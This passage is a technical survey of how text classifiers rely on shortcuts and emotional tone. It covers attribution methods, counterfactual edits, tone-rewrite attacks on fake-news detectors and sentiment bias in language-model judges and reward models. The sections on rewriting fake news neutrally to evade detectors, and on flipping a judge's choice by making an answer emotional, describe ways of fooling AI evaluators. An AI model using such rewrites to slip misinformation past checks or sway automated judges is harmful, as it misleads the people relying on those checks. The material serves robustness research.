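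IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model's output, x the text as a list of numbers, x′ the baseline, and α the position between the two, from 0 to 1. A neural network represents each word by many numbers, so a word's score is the sum of the scores of its numbers. The scores for the whole text add up to f(x) − f(x′), according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum, which needs between 20 and 300 steps to come within 5%, according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019).

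The bag-of-words model from earlier gave "great" a weight of +1.5, "love" +1.2 and "delay" −0.8. It gives an empty text, the baseline, a 50% probability of being "positive" and the airport post 87%, leaving 37 percentage points to divide among the words. In this simple model, each word's share is proportional to its weight, so "great" gets +29.2 points, "love" +23.4 and "delay" −15.6.

The inventors of integrated gradients justified it with two requirements. If two inputs differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must have a non-zero score. Two networks that always give the same outputs must also get the same scores. The inventors argued that only integrated gradients met their full set of requirements, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later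 proved that it is the only method to satisfy certain other sets of requirements. The choice of baseline still affects the scores, and no rule determines which baseline to use.

An importance score measures how far a word moved the prediction. Whether the word should have moved it that far depends on what the writer meant, so a high score for "love" doesn't show that the model made a mistake. The same bag-of-words model gives "I love strawberry ice cream" a probability of 76.9%, and the entire 26.9-point rise comes from "love". The word scores higher in this sentence, which the model gets right, than in the airport post, which it gets wrong.

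Integrated gradients also scores each word separately, but the mistake in the airport post involves how "love" combines with a Friday night at the airport. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", the paper that introduced integrated gradients, states that the method doesn't address such interactions.

### Comparing scores across datasets

If a word is important only when the reviews are about films, it may be a shortcut. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, turned this idea into a three-step search:

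1. A program runs a trained BERT model on a set of reviews and calculates each word's average importance. The main experiments used attention scores, which record how much weight BERT gives each word when it builds its summary of the text. Rare words get a penalty, because a few chance occurrences can give them a high score.
2. The program does the same with reviews of something else, puts both sets of scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts one from the other. "Good" should score highly for both films and restaurants, but "Spielberg" only for films.
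3. The program replaces each remaining suspect with synonyms. "Delicious" looks suspicious after the second step because film reviewers rarely use it, but replacing it with a synonym should make little difference. By contrast, changing "iPhone" to "ipod" in a review of a TV remote flipped the prediction from positive to negative.

Three annotators then judged whether each suspected shortcut determined the sentiment of the sentences that contained it. If it didn't, the researchers counted it as a true shortcut. The table gives the percentage of true shortcuts among the top 50 words after each step.

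| Reviews | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Restaurants (Yelp) | 18 | 30 | 56 |
| Kitchen goods (Amazon) | 78 | 100 | 100 |

Many of the kitchen words were brand names, such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex". Using integrated gradients instead of attention made little difference, and the final figures were 34% for films and 60% for restaurants. When the researchers hid the confirmed shortcuts during training, a model trained on kitchen reviews improved from 71.5% to 72.8% on film reviews.

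This search would not find the problem with the airport post. "Great" and "love" are important in every collection of reviews, so the second step removes them from the list of suspected shortcuts. But these words stop indicating praise whenever a writer is sarcastic, which happens within a single collection, and comparing averages between collections can't reveal that.

### How much a word affects the label

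Importance scores describe a model, whereas a treatment effect can describe the labels that people gave. The term "treatment effect" comes from medicine, where it means the difference in outcome with and without a treatment. For text, the treatment is the presence of a word, and the outcome is the label. If a word changes a model's predictions much more than it changes the labels, the model relies on that word too heavily.

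Researchers can't observe the label that a review would have received without one of its words, so Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, looked for similar sentences instead. For each sentence s containing the word w, their program used BERT to compare the five words on either side of w with contexts in sentences that lacked it, and chose the closest match, s*. With labels of 1 for positive and −1 for negative, the effect of w over N sentences is:

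τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

For example, the program matched "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive sentence, with "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. The difference between their labels is 2, which suggests "refreshing" matters. It also matched "under the direction of spielberg" with "under the direction of kevin". Both sentences were positive, so the difference is 0.

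Close matches are often missing, so Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier to separate genuine words from spurious ones. Its inputs included the estimated effect and the quality of the matches. Given one word of each kind, it ranked them correctly 66–82% of the time, depending on the dataset. Removing the words it rated most spurious raised scores on the same kind of ranking measure by up to 20 points for film sentences where those words pointed to the wrong label. It lowered scores by about 20 points for sentences where they pointed to the right one.

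A single average can hide large differences between contexts. As Wang and Culotta note, "joke" is positive in a remark about a funny man and negative in "This movie is a joke".

The average effect of "love" may be surprisingly small. IMDB film reviews that contain it are 18.4 percentage points more likely to be positive, but Frees and Pollack (2025), in *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, estimated that the word itself adds only 2.9 points. Their network has two outputs. One, g, predicts the sentiment, and the other, α, gives each review a weight to correct for other differences between reviews with and without "love", such as how often they mention romance. The estimate is:

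effect = mean of [g(X, 1) − g(X, 0)] + mean of [α(Z) × (Y − g(Z))]

Z is the full review, Y is its label, and X is everything in the review except "love". The 1 and 0 stand for the versions with and without "love". The program creates the missing version by adding "love" to the start of a review that lacks it or masking the word where it occurs. The second term corrects the estimate for errors in the predicted sentiment.

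A low figure is plausible because "love" does not always express approval of the film under review. In a random sample of reviews, characters fall in love, one reviewer mentions the film *Love Actually*, and another loved the original *Boogeyman* but disliked the film under review. The exact figure is much less certain than the reported range of 2.3 to 3.4 points suggests. Frees and Pollack checked their method by adding a meaningless word, such as "artichoke", to some reviews and changing labels to create a known effect. The training procedure they later used for "love" gave estimates that were off by 5 to 13 points on average, which is more than the estimated effect of "love". The method also assumes that comparable reviews exist with and without the word, and the researchers acknowledge that long reviews violate this assumption.

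Even a word that clearly expresses an opinion can have a small effect if other words express the same opinion. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this in Kindle reviews in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, a positive word had an average effect of 0.547 when the other positive and negative words in the sentence balanced out. The average fell to 0.239 when the sentence had three more positive words than negative ones. For example, "This movie is excellent and marvelous" stays positive without "excellent" because "marvelous" remains.

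Cheng and colleagues therefore estimate the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency that Joshi, Pan and He used to classify features. If p₁ is the chance that a text is positive with a positive word and p₀ the chance without it, their formulas simplify to:

necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

With invented values of 98% for p₁ and 90% for p₀, the effect is only 8 points and the necessity about 8%, but the sufficiency is 80%, meaning that the word would turn 80% of the texts that are negative without it into positive ones. The researchers rank words by both probabilities and train a classifier to rely mainly on the highest-ranked ones. A BERT model trained this way on food reviews classified 78.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 76.9% after ordinary training.

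The formulas assume that a positive word never makes a text more negative. Cheng and colleagues concede that negation breaks this assumption, and sarcasm does too. For example, adding "great" to "Another delay" turns what could be a neutral report into a clear complaint: "Great, another delay."

### Templates and contrast sets

A tester who edits a text knows exactly what has changed, which avoids much of this statistical uncertainty. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a tool that generates large numbers of test cases. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes its three types of test, illustrated here with invented examples:

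- A minimum functionality test uses simple texts with an obvious label, such as "I love this airline."
- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the label the same, such as replacing the name of one airport with another.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a particular direction, such as adding "I hate this airline."

A team responsible for a commercial sentiment model found new bugs with CheckList, even after testing the model extensively. In another study, people who used the tool found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't. But templates work best for literal language. A test that adds "I love this airline" to a text and requires a more positive answer would be wrong for the airport post.

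People can choose edits with the context in mind. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a sample of texts close to an original text x, each with its correct label. A text x′ is close to x if d(x, x′) < ε, where d measures the difference between two texts and ε is a chosen limit. A model is consistent on the set only if it labels every text in it correctly.

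A contrast set for the airport post could contain the original, the "Ugh, another delay" version, and "Great, no delay. I just love getting home early on a Friday night." The correct labels are negative, negative and positive. A program that always answers "negative" gets two of the three right, and so does one that outputs the polarity of the strongest affect word, so neither is consistent on the set.

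### Revised film reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, collected edits on a much larger scale. They paid crowd workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, without making unnecessary changes, and obtained 2,440 pairs of original and revised reviews. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another made praise sarcastic by putting quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" and adding "who are they kidding?"

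The researchers then trained a BiLSTM network on either or both versions. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Original reviews | Revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3 | 55.7 |
| Revised reviews | 62.5 | 89.1 |
| Both | 81.7 | 92.0 |

The model trained on the original reviews did little better than guessing on the revised ones. BERT's accuracy fell less.

This drop probably has more to do with other words than with affect words. The workers often changed the words that expressed an opinion and left the plot, actors and genre alone, so a classifier that used only affect words should have responded to many of these changes. The BiLSTM's failure suggests that it also relied on words the workers had left in place, and Kaushik and colleagues found that genre stopped predicting sentiment once they combined the two sets. Sarcastic revisions are an exception,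 because "deep" and "realistic" remain but no longer count as praise.

The combined training set was also twice as large, which may account for part of the improvement. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested this for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Adding revised examples helped, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones, and the revised examples sometimes made models worse on examples designed to be hard.

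Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why training on edits can backfire. If an edit changes every feature that really determines the label, the unchanged features appear equally often with both labels, so the model learns to ignore them. But if the edit changes only some of those features, the model also learns to ignore the ones left unchanged. For example, if workers always reversed a review's sentiment by replacing its adjectives, "delay" and "Friday night at the airport" would appear equally often in positive and negative texts. A model trained on these pairs would give those phrases no weight, although it needs them to recognise the sarcasm in the airport post.

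Joshi and He worked this out for a simple linear model. They measured the strength of a group of features by the squared length of its average vector, μ, and set the strength of all genuine features together to 1. Under their assumptions, training on edits gives a larger error than ordinary training if:

‖μ_edited‖² < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767

So edits that cover less than about 77% of the genuine signal do more harm than good in this model.

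Joshi and He's experiments with RoBERTa gave mixed support. On the sentence-pair task, a model trained on edits that inserted words scored 79.3% on new edits of the same type but only 55.0% on edits that changed a negation, compared with 69.3% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. But on a question-answering dataset, training with word replacements beat ordinary training on all five types of edit. Joshi and He did not test sentiment, but the workers who revised the film reviews could also have edited each one in many ways. When two of them revised the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, so one revision per review probably leaves many genuine features untouched.

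More varied edits may help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make larger changes to texts, and in some settings their examples improved sentiment classifiers more than manual edits did.

### UNMASK: finding patterns and testing them

The methods so far either find suspicious words or test the effect of edits. UNMASK, the system that Ravuru and Srivastava built, does both automatically:

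1. GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns "true" or "false" for any text. One pattern for film reviews checks for "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful".
2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty lines. The system also merges patterns that are nearly the same.
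3. Statistical tests select up to ten patterns that have a clear association with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking.
4. The system looks at texts that contain a pattern but have a different label from the one it usually goes with. It keeps the pattern only if the classifier gives these texts the usual label more often than it does texts without the pattern.
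5. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label of the edited text without seeing the original one.

The system then compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after each edit:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

If the probability falls from 90% to 75%, Δp is −15 percentage points. A pattern counts as exploited if the average fall is larger than 3 points and statistically significant.

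On the sentence-pair task, the test confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. For instance, removing negation words from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points. The pattern with the strongest statistical association failed the test for both models, but that test had only 27 usable pairs and could easily have missed a real effect.

On film-review sentiment, the system found ten patterns each in SST-2 and IMDB, all lists of affect words or similar evaluative phrases. Five from SST-2 and eight from IMDB occurred often enough for the causal test, and none of these counted as exploited. The average fall was 0.26 percentage points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB.

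### Why removing affect words made no difference

Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result. Words like "superb" correlate with a positive label because they express what the task measures, so in their view a working test should not flag them as shortcuts.

That is a good reason to treat affect words as legitimate evidence, but it doesn't explain why removing them had so little effect. A model that used "superb" properly would still become less confident if the word were deleted without being replaced.

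The editing instructions are a better explanation. GPT-4o had to remove the listed words but keep the review's sentiment. The general instructions forbade simple synonym swaps, but a review can't stay positive unless some other sign of approval remains. For example, "I love this film, and the ending is wonderful" could become "The ending of this film is wonderful." A program that outputs the polarity of the strongest affect word would label both versions positive. Its Δp for "love" would be zero, so it would pass the test even though it uses only affect words.

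Cheng and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, since they found that a positive word matters much less when others are present. IMDB reviews average 231 words, so a review that contains "superb" probably contains other praise too. UNMASK therefore shows only that BERT's answers didn't depend on any one of the tested word lists. BERT may still have relied on the overall polarity of the wording. Testing that would require an edit that reverses the polarity of the wording but keeps the meaning, as in iSarcasmEval's pairs of sarcastic and literal texts.

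The paper's screening step hints that affect words misled BERT. All eight IMDB patterns passed it, meaning that BERT unusually often gave the label associated with a pattern to reviews that contained the pattern but had the opposite label. This doesn't prove that the words caused the errors, because a negative review containing "superb" may well include sincere praise for one of the actors.

The sentiment test was also smaller than the others. Ravuru and Srivastava trained one model, BERT, from one random starting point, while the other tasks involved two models and three starting points each. The choice of model can matter, as three of the sentence-pair patterns affected BERT but not RoBERTa. A human reviewer checked 50 edits for the sentence-pair task and 50 for toxicity, but none for sentiment.

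### Large effects on toxicity

For toxicity, by contrast, both models exploited all ten patterns that UNMASK selected in CivilComments, a collection of comments on news sites. The table gives the average change in the probability of "toxic", in percentage points, for five of them.

| Pattern removed | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Terms for sexual orientation | −49.4 | −47.6 |
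| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 |

The human reviewer judged that the labels were still correct for 49 of the 50 edited comments. If that holds for the rest, the hostile comments were still harmful after the edits, even though the classifiers rated them as far less toxic.

These results also weaken the researchers' explanation for sentiment. Insults are part of what a toxicity label measures, just as praise is part of what a sentiment label measures, yet removing insults had the largest effect. This may be because a positive review without "superb" usually contains other praise, while a hostile comment without insults can contain few words that the classifier associates with toxicity.

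The figures overstate the effect of each pattern because GPT-4o tried to remove all the patterns in a comment at once. An edit that deleted "idiot" may also have deleted "you" and a religious term. In a stricter test on BERT, GPT-4o removed one pattern and kept the others. Nine of the ten patterns, including insults, still had a significant effect, and only interjections did not.

### Using the patterns to correct a model

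Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns to reduce the models' reliance on shortcuts. Their most successful method for toxicity, deep feature reweighting, retrains only a model's final layer. For each pattern, the retraining data contains equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts with and without the pattern, so the pattern no longer predicts the label.

They measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight demographic groups and reported the lowest of the 16 figures. Reweighting raised the lowest accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study that relied on people to label the demographic groups had reached 70.1%. With reweighting, BERT's average accuracy fell slightly, from 92.6% to 91.0%.

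When the researchers instead used the ten single words with the strongest statistical link to toxicity, BERT reached only 64.8%. All ten were insults, so balancing them did not directly address the link between demographic terms and toxicity. However, the insult list did better than UNMASK's patterns, at 69.3% against 66.0%, with another method that trains the model alongside a simple one that uses only the patterns. With UNMASK's patterns, this method caused fewer false alarms on harmless comments about the eight groups but missed more of the toxic ones.

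For sentiment, correcting BERT for the eight IMDB patterns helped little. Reweighting lowered its accuracy from 92.1% to 91.9% on IMDB and from 79.0% to 75.3% on tweets. LEACE, a much cruder method that erases the information associated with the patterns from the model's internal representation, cut accuracy to 72.2% on IMDB and 62.8% on tweets.

Ravuru and Srivastava think LEACE erased the model's information about sentiment in general. If so, BERT depended heavily on polarity even though removing the words on any one list hardly affected it. But LEACE also lowered BERT's score on the sentence-pair task by about 15 points, so some of its effect may come from general damage to the model.

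## Rewriting experiments: changing the tone of news and answers while keeping the facts

UNMASK's edits kept each review's overall sentiment, so they couldn't show whether a classifier relies on the emotional tone of a whole text. Testing that requires changing the tone throughout, which would usually change the correct label for a sentiment classifier too. Researchers have therefore mainly used such rewrites on two tasks where tone should matter little: deciding whether a news story is true and which of two answers to a question is better.

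### How the experiments work

Researchers instruct a language model to rewrite each text in another tone without changing the facts. For example, "The airline cancelled 40 flights on Friday" might become "Shockingly, the airline cancelled 40 flights on Friday." People or a second model check that both versions make the same factual claims. The classifier then labels both versions, and the researchers count how many labels change.

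When a classifier can only answer "real" or "fake" and a rewrite that keeps the facts flips its verdict, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. The share of flips therefore measures how much the classifier relies on whatever the rewrite changed. But some classifiers give different verdicts when run twice on the same text, so researchers also need the flip rate for unchanged texts. The direction of the flips matters too, because ten flips from "fake" to "real" and ten the other way make the verdicts less stable but no more favourable overall.

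### Fake news in three tones

Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, tested fake-news detectors on two collections of articles, each half real and half fake. The PolitiFact test set has 90 articles, mostly about politics, and the GossipCop test set has 1,584 about celebrities. They prompted a language model to rewrite each article in positive, negative and neutral versions without changing any facts, summarising or expanding the article.

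An expert on misinformation compared 30 of the PolitiFact rewrites with the originals, ten for each tone. All ten neutral rewrites preserved the facts, but three of the negative ones did not, mostly because the language model had altered quotations to make them sound negative. Ten articles per tone is a small sample. If a quarter of all neutral rewrites changed a fact, a sample of ten would still contain no such rewrites about 6% of the time.

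The researchers first assumed that real news tends to sound positive and fake news negative, as an earlier study had found. To make the task harder, they gave the detectors negative versions of the real articles and positive versions of the fake ones. The table gives the average of the F-scores for real and fake news.

| Detector | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, rewritten | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, rewritten |
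|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.3 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 58.0 |
| SheepDog | 89.9 | 78.4 | 77.1 | 70.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 72.7 | 67.7 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.4 | 53.3 | 46.8 | 41.4 |

RoBERTa and SheepDog were trained on labelled news, and SheepDog's training was also meant to make it robust to changes in publishing style. LLaMA and Qwen were only given a prompt asking whether the article was fake or real. Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that the trained detectors are less robust because their scores fell further. But LLaMA's and Qwen's scores had less room to fall, since guessing would score about 50 and both models were already close to that on GossipCop.

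The researchers then gave LLaMA all three versions of every article. The next table, calculated from their counts of changed verdicts, gives the percentage of articles that LLaMA labelled real. (The counts omit one positive rewrite of a real PolitiFact article, but the published F-score implies that LLaMA labelled it real.)

| Version | PolitiFact, real | PolitiFact, fake | GossipCop, real | GossipCop, fake |
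|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 51 | 80 | 66 |
| Positive | 73 | 44 | 49 | 45 |
| Negative | 71 | 33 | 46 | 36 |
| Neutral | 89 | 64 | 80 | 75 |

Fake articles were most likely to pass as real in their neutral versions. A positive tone didn't help them, contrary to the researchers' first assumption. Both emotional tones made LLaMA answer "fake" more often, whether or not the article was true. Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest this is because reputable news agencies try to report neutrally, while fake news often uses emotion to persuade.

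The same language model wrote all three versions, so its general writing habits can't easily explain why LLaMA classified 75% of the neutral fake articles on GossipCop as real but only 36% of the negative ones. Altered quotations may explain part of the difference, because a real article with a changed quotation is no longer entirely accurate.

### Detectors that err in the other direction

Tahmasebi and colleagues describe a general bias towards treating neutral news as real, but their other results show that the bias depends on the detector. The next table gives the percentage of neutral rewrites that each detector labelled real, calculated from the published recalls. AdSent is the researchers' own detector.

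| Detector | PolitiFact, real | PolitiFact, fake | GossipCop, real | GossipCop, fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SheepDog | 69 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 89 | 64 | 80 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96 | 78 | 99 | 96 |
| AdSent | 91 | 16 | 89 | 28 |

Qwen labelled almost every neutral GossipCop article real, while SheepDog labelled almost every one fake. SheepDog had classified emotional rewrites of the same articles fairly well, so machine-written text in general was probably not the problem. Neutral wording evidently affects both kinds of detector, but making a fake story neutral would not help it evade SheepDog.

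AdSent is a version of LLaMA fine-tuned only on neutral rewrites. It also neutralises each new article before classifying it, so tone should have little effect on the verdict. Its F-score on the neutral PolitiFact articles was 87.8, compared with 83.0 for SheepDog and 59.3 for LLaMA without fine-tuning. On GossipCop, AdSent scored 78.3, SheepDog 39.6 and LLaMA 48.7.

AdSent also did better than SheepDog on a test designed for SheepDog, in which real articles are written in the style of tabloids such as *The Sun* and fake ones in the style of CNN or *The New York Times*. AdSent scored between 84.4 and 87.7 on the four versions of this test, and SheepDog scored between 79.9 and 82.4.

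These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from removing sentiment. Unlike untrained LLaMA, AdSent was trained on labelled news, and it uses a much larger language model than SheepDog. A fairer comparison would be to train the same LLaMA model on the original articles, then test both it and AdSent on original and neutral articles.

### Fact-checking without the claim

The detectors in the 2026 study were given only the article, so they could rely on little besides its wording and what they had learned in training. A fact-checking model is also given evidence, such as search results, which it is supposed to compare with the claim. In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022) asked whether such models were "fact-checking" or "gut-checking". They built on a finding by Casper Hansen and colleagues that these models could do as well or better when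 given only the evidence. A model that isn't given the claim can't be checking it, so it must be using something else, such as the style of the search results.

Kelk and colleagues trained BERT to label claims from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact as true, false or mixed, using ten Google News results for each claim as evidence. They then altered the texts in ways meant to remove emotion and style. One filter kept only nouns, verbs and adjectives, another removed very common words such as "we" and "will", and a neural network made formal text informal. The table gives the F-score with both claim and evidence, and the gain from including the claim. A negative gain means the model did better without the claim.

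| Treatment | Snopes, F-score | Snopes, gain from claim | PolitiFact, F-score | PolitiFact, gain from claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.295 | −0.003 | 0.282 | −0.038 |
| Nouns, verbs and adjectives only | 0.340 | +0.046 | 0.285 | −0.022 |
| Common words removed | 0.304 | +0.043 | 0.303 | −0.023 |
| Formal to informal | 0.332 | +0.028 | not tested | not tested |
| Emotion intensities added | 0.344 | +0.038 | 0.318 | −0.015 |

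On Snopes, giving BERT the claim helped only after the researchers had altered the texts. They interpret this as a sign that BERT had relied on style and now had to compare the claim with the evidence. On PolitiFact, BERT still did better without the claim after every alteration.

The study is weak evidence about emotion specifically. The first filter produced the largest gain from the claim, but it keeps adjectives such as "awful" and verbs such as "love", so most affect words remain. The scores are also very low. Random guessing would score about 0.33 with three equally common labels, and less with uneven ones.

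### Emotion as a weighted feature

The last treatment in the table adds information about emotion instead of removing it. Kelk and colleagues used a lexicon that rates about 6,000 words for the intensity of eight emotions. "Interrupt" has an anger score of 0.333 and "rage" has 0.911. Their program adds up the scores for each emotion in each search result, and a trained attention layer sets how much weight each result's emotional profile gets. This model had the highest F-score on both sites. A version that only counted emotional words did slightly worse, and on Snopes, including the claim did not improve its score.

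This success suggests that emotion helps to predict the label. The researchers also take it as confirmation that fact-checking models rely on emotionally charged style, but it doesn't show that the original BERT used emotion. If BERT had already made full use of it, adding the emotion scores should have made little difference.

Their proposal also raises the question of whether emotional style is legitimate evidence that a text is unreliable. There is a reasonable case that it is, because careful publishers tend to avoid emotional language, so a reader who knows nothing else about an article can learn something from its tone. But tone is evidence about the kind of source that wrote the article, and only indirectly about whether its claims are true.

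Tone is also easy to change. Suppose 70 of 100 fake stories and 30 of 100 real ones are emotional. A detector that labels every emotional story fake, and every other story real, correctly labels 140 of the 200, or 70%. If the writers of the fake stories then use a tool to make them all neutral in tone, the detector catches none of them but still flags 30 real ones, so its accuracy falls to 35%. Kelk and colleagues warn that people could use emotional writing to get around fact-checking models.

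Emotional style therefore seems an acceptable reason to check a story sooner, but not to call it false. Tahmasebi and colleagues' results suggest that some detectors use emotional style to classify stories as true or false.

### Emotional answers and language-model judges

Developers often use a language model as a judge, to score answers or choose the better of two. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether emotional tone affects the judge's choice. GPT-4-Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer to each of 500 questions, mostly about mathematics and science. Six judges compared each pair before and after GPT-4-Turbo rewrote one of the answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful.

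The robustness rate is the share of pairs for which the judge's choice stays the same:

RR = (number of unchanged choices) / (number of pairs)

When nothing changed between the two rounds, the judges repeated their choice in 97.0–99.9% of cases, so chance explains very few of the flips. The table gives robustness rates in percent. The four middle columns are for emotional versions of the better answer, and the last column is the average for emotional versions of the worse answer.

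| Judge | Overall | Cheerful | Sad | Angry | Fearful | Worse answer emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.4 | 80.3 | 65.9 | 63.9 | 63.9 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 65.3 | 68.2 | 27.1 | 36.6 | 25.4 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 72.7 | 34.3 | 24.3 | 35.5 | 98.2 |
| GLM-4 | 67.9 | 77.0 | 30.6 | 38.0 | 27.1 | 92.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.0 | 60.9 | 25.9 | 25.6 | 26.0 | 97.3 |
| Qwen2-72B | 65.1 | 72.6 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 23.8 | 91.3 |

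The overall rates hide most of the effect because they average cases where the worse answer was made emotional with cases where the better one was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always kept its choice when the worse answer became emotional, since that answer usually lost anyway. But when the better answer became sad, angry or fearful, Claude changed its choice in about three quarters of cases. The judges mostly preferred answers without emotion. They weren't simply rewarding positive words, since even a cheerful tone made them less likely to choose the better answer.

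Whether a judge is wrong to change its choice after a tone rewrite depends on what it is supposed to assess. In one example, the question is whether "laughter" would be on a dictionary page that runs from "lever" to "litter". Claude 3.5 Sonnet first preferred a formal answer. When that answer was rewritten in an angry tone, ending with "Get it right!", Claude called its tone "confrontational and condescending" and chose the other answer. That objection is reasonable if the judge is assessing helpfulness. If it is assessing accuracy, it should have noticed that the formal answer correctly says no but gives a false reason, that "laughter" comes after "litter", when it actually comes before "lever". Claude described this explanation as accurate both before and after the rewrite.

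### Newer judges

Several studies from 2026 report smaller effects, but most tested an easier situation. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. A language model removed emotion from the better answer and added it to the worse one. Another model then discarded pairs whose ranking seemed to have changed, leaving 397. The researchers counted how many of each judge's correct choices became wrong.

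This happened to 3.0% of the correct choices by Kimi-K2, 5.5% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6.7% by DeepSeek-R1, 8.3% by o4-mini and 22.3% by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Four smaller models trained specifically to grade answers did worse than most of the others, with rates from 20.6% to 51.4%.

These figures don't show that newer judges no longer have the problem. A judge biased against emotional wording will do well on this test, because the emotional answer is always the worse one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed only 2.7% of its choices in the comparable part of Ye and colleagues' test, but did poorly when the better answer was emotional.

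Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three current models as judges on 500 science questions, with answers altered to test whether the models favor positive framing. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 86.4% of cases, gpt-oss-120b in 86.2% and Gemma 4 in 78.9%. Some of the errors may have nothing to do with tone, since judges also make mistakes on plainly worded answers.

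A warning about sentiment bias raised Claude's accuracy to 90.8% and Gemma's to 81.2%, but slightly lowered gpt-oss-120b's. Asking each judge to review its first decision for this bias helped all three. But Claude did just as well when the instruction mentioned only "any systematic bias", so part of the improvement may have come from answering the question a second time.

Studies also differ in what they mean by sentiment. The "positive" rewrites in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) add a few neutral, scholarly terms to an answer, which is close to the opposite of a cheerful tone. People checked that the rewrites kept the same rated quality.

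### Training judges on emotional answers

Zhou and colleagues also tried to remove the bias through training. They created additional wrong answers that emphasised misleading features, including emotional language, invented citations and confident wording, and trained judges to reject them. Across the 12 types of bias they tested, the share of correct choices that became wrong fell from 26.9% to 10.8% for the model Qwen2.5-7B.

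The accuracy figures suggest that the model learned to treat the added features as signs of a bad answer, which they usually were in both the training data and the test. Before this training, the model chose correctly in 71.8% of the original pairs and 61.4% of the altered ones. Afterwards, the figures were 72.1% and 77.4%. A judge that ignored the added features should do about equally well on both, but this one did better on the altered pairs. Such a judge might reject a correct answer because it sounds enthusiastic. Testing for this would require pairs in which the better answer is the emotional one, as in Ye and colleagues' study.

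### Reward models

A reward model scores answers, and developers use these scores to train a chatbot to give higher-scoring answers. A bias in the scores can therefore affect how the chatbot writes. When Zhou and colleagues added emotion to the worse answer, it reversed 4.7–14.9% of the correct choices by seven reward models.

Some reward models favour warm or positive language. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that ten models scored positive words higher than negative ones, though the prompt asked for the "greatest thing ever", which calls for a positive word. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that learned to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with "love". This model gave high scores to emotional, empathetic messages and was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.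 The developers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

### When a rewrite changes more than the tone

A language model that changes a text's tone may also correct its spelling, tidy its formatting or make it longer, and any of these changes could explain a flipped verdict. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *RATE* by testing whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its reward. They added typing errors to the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite them to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the errors. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if starting with a vowel lowered the reward by two points.

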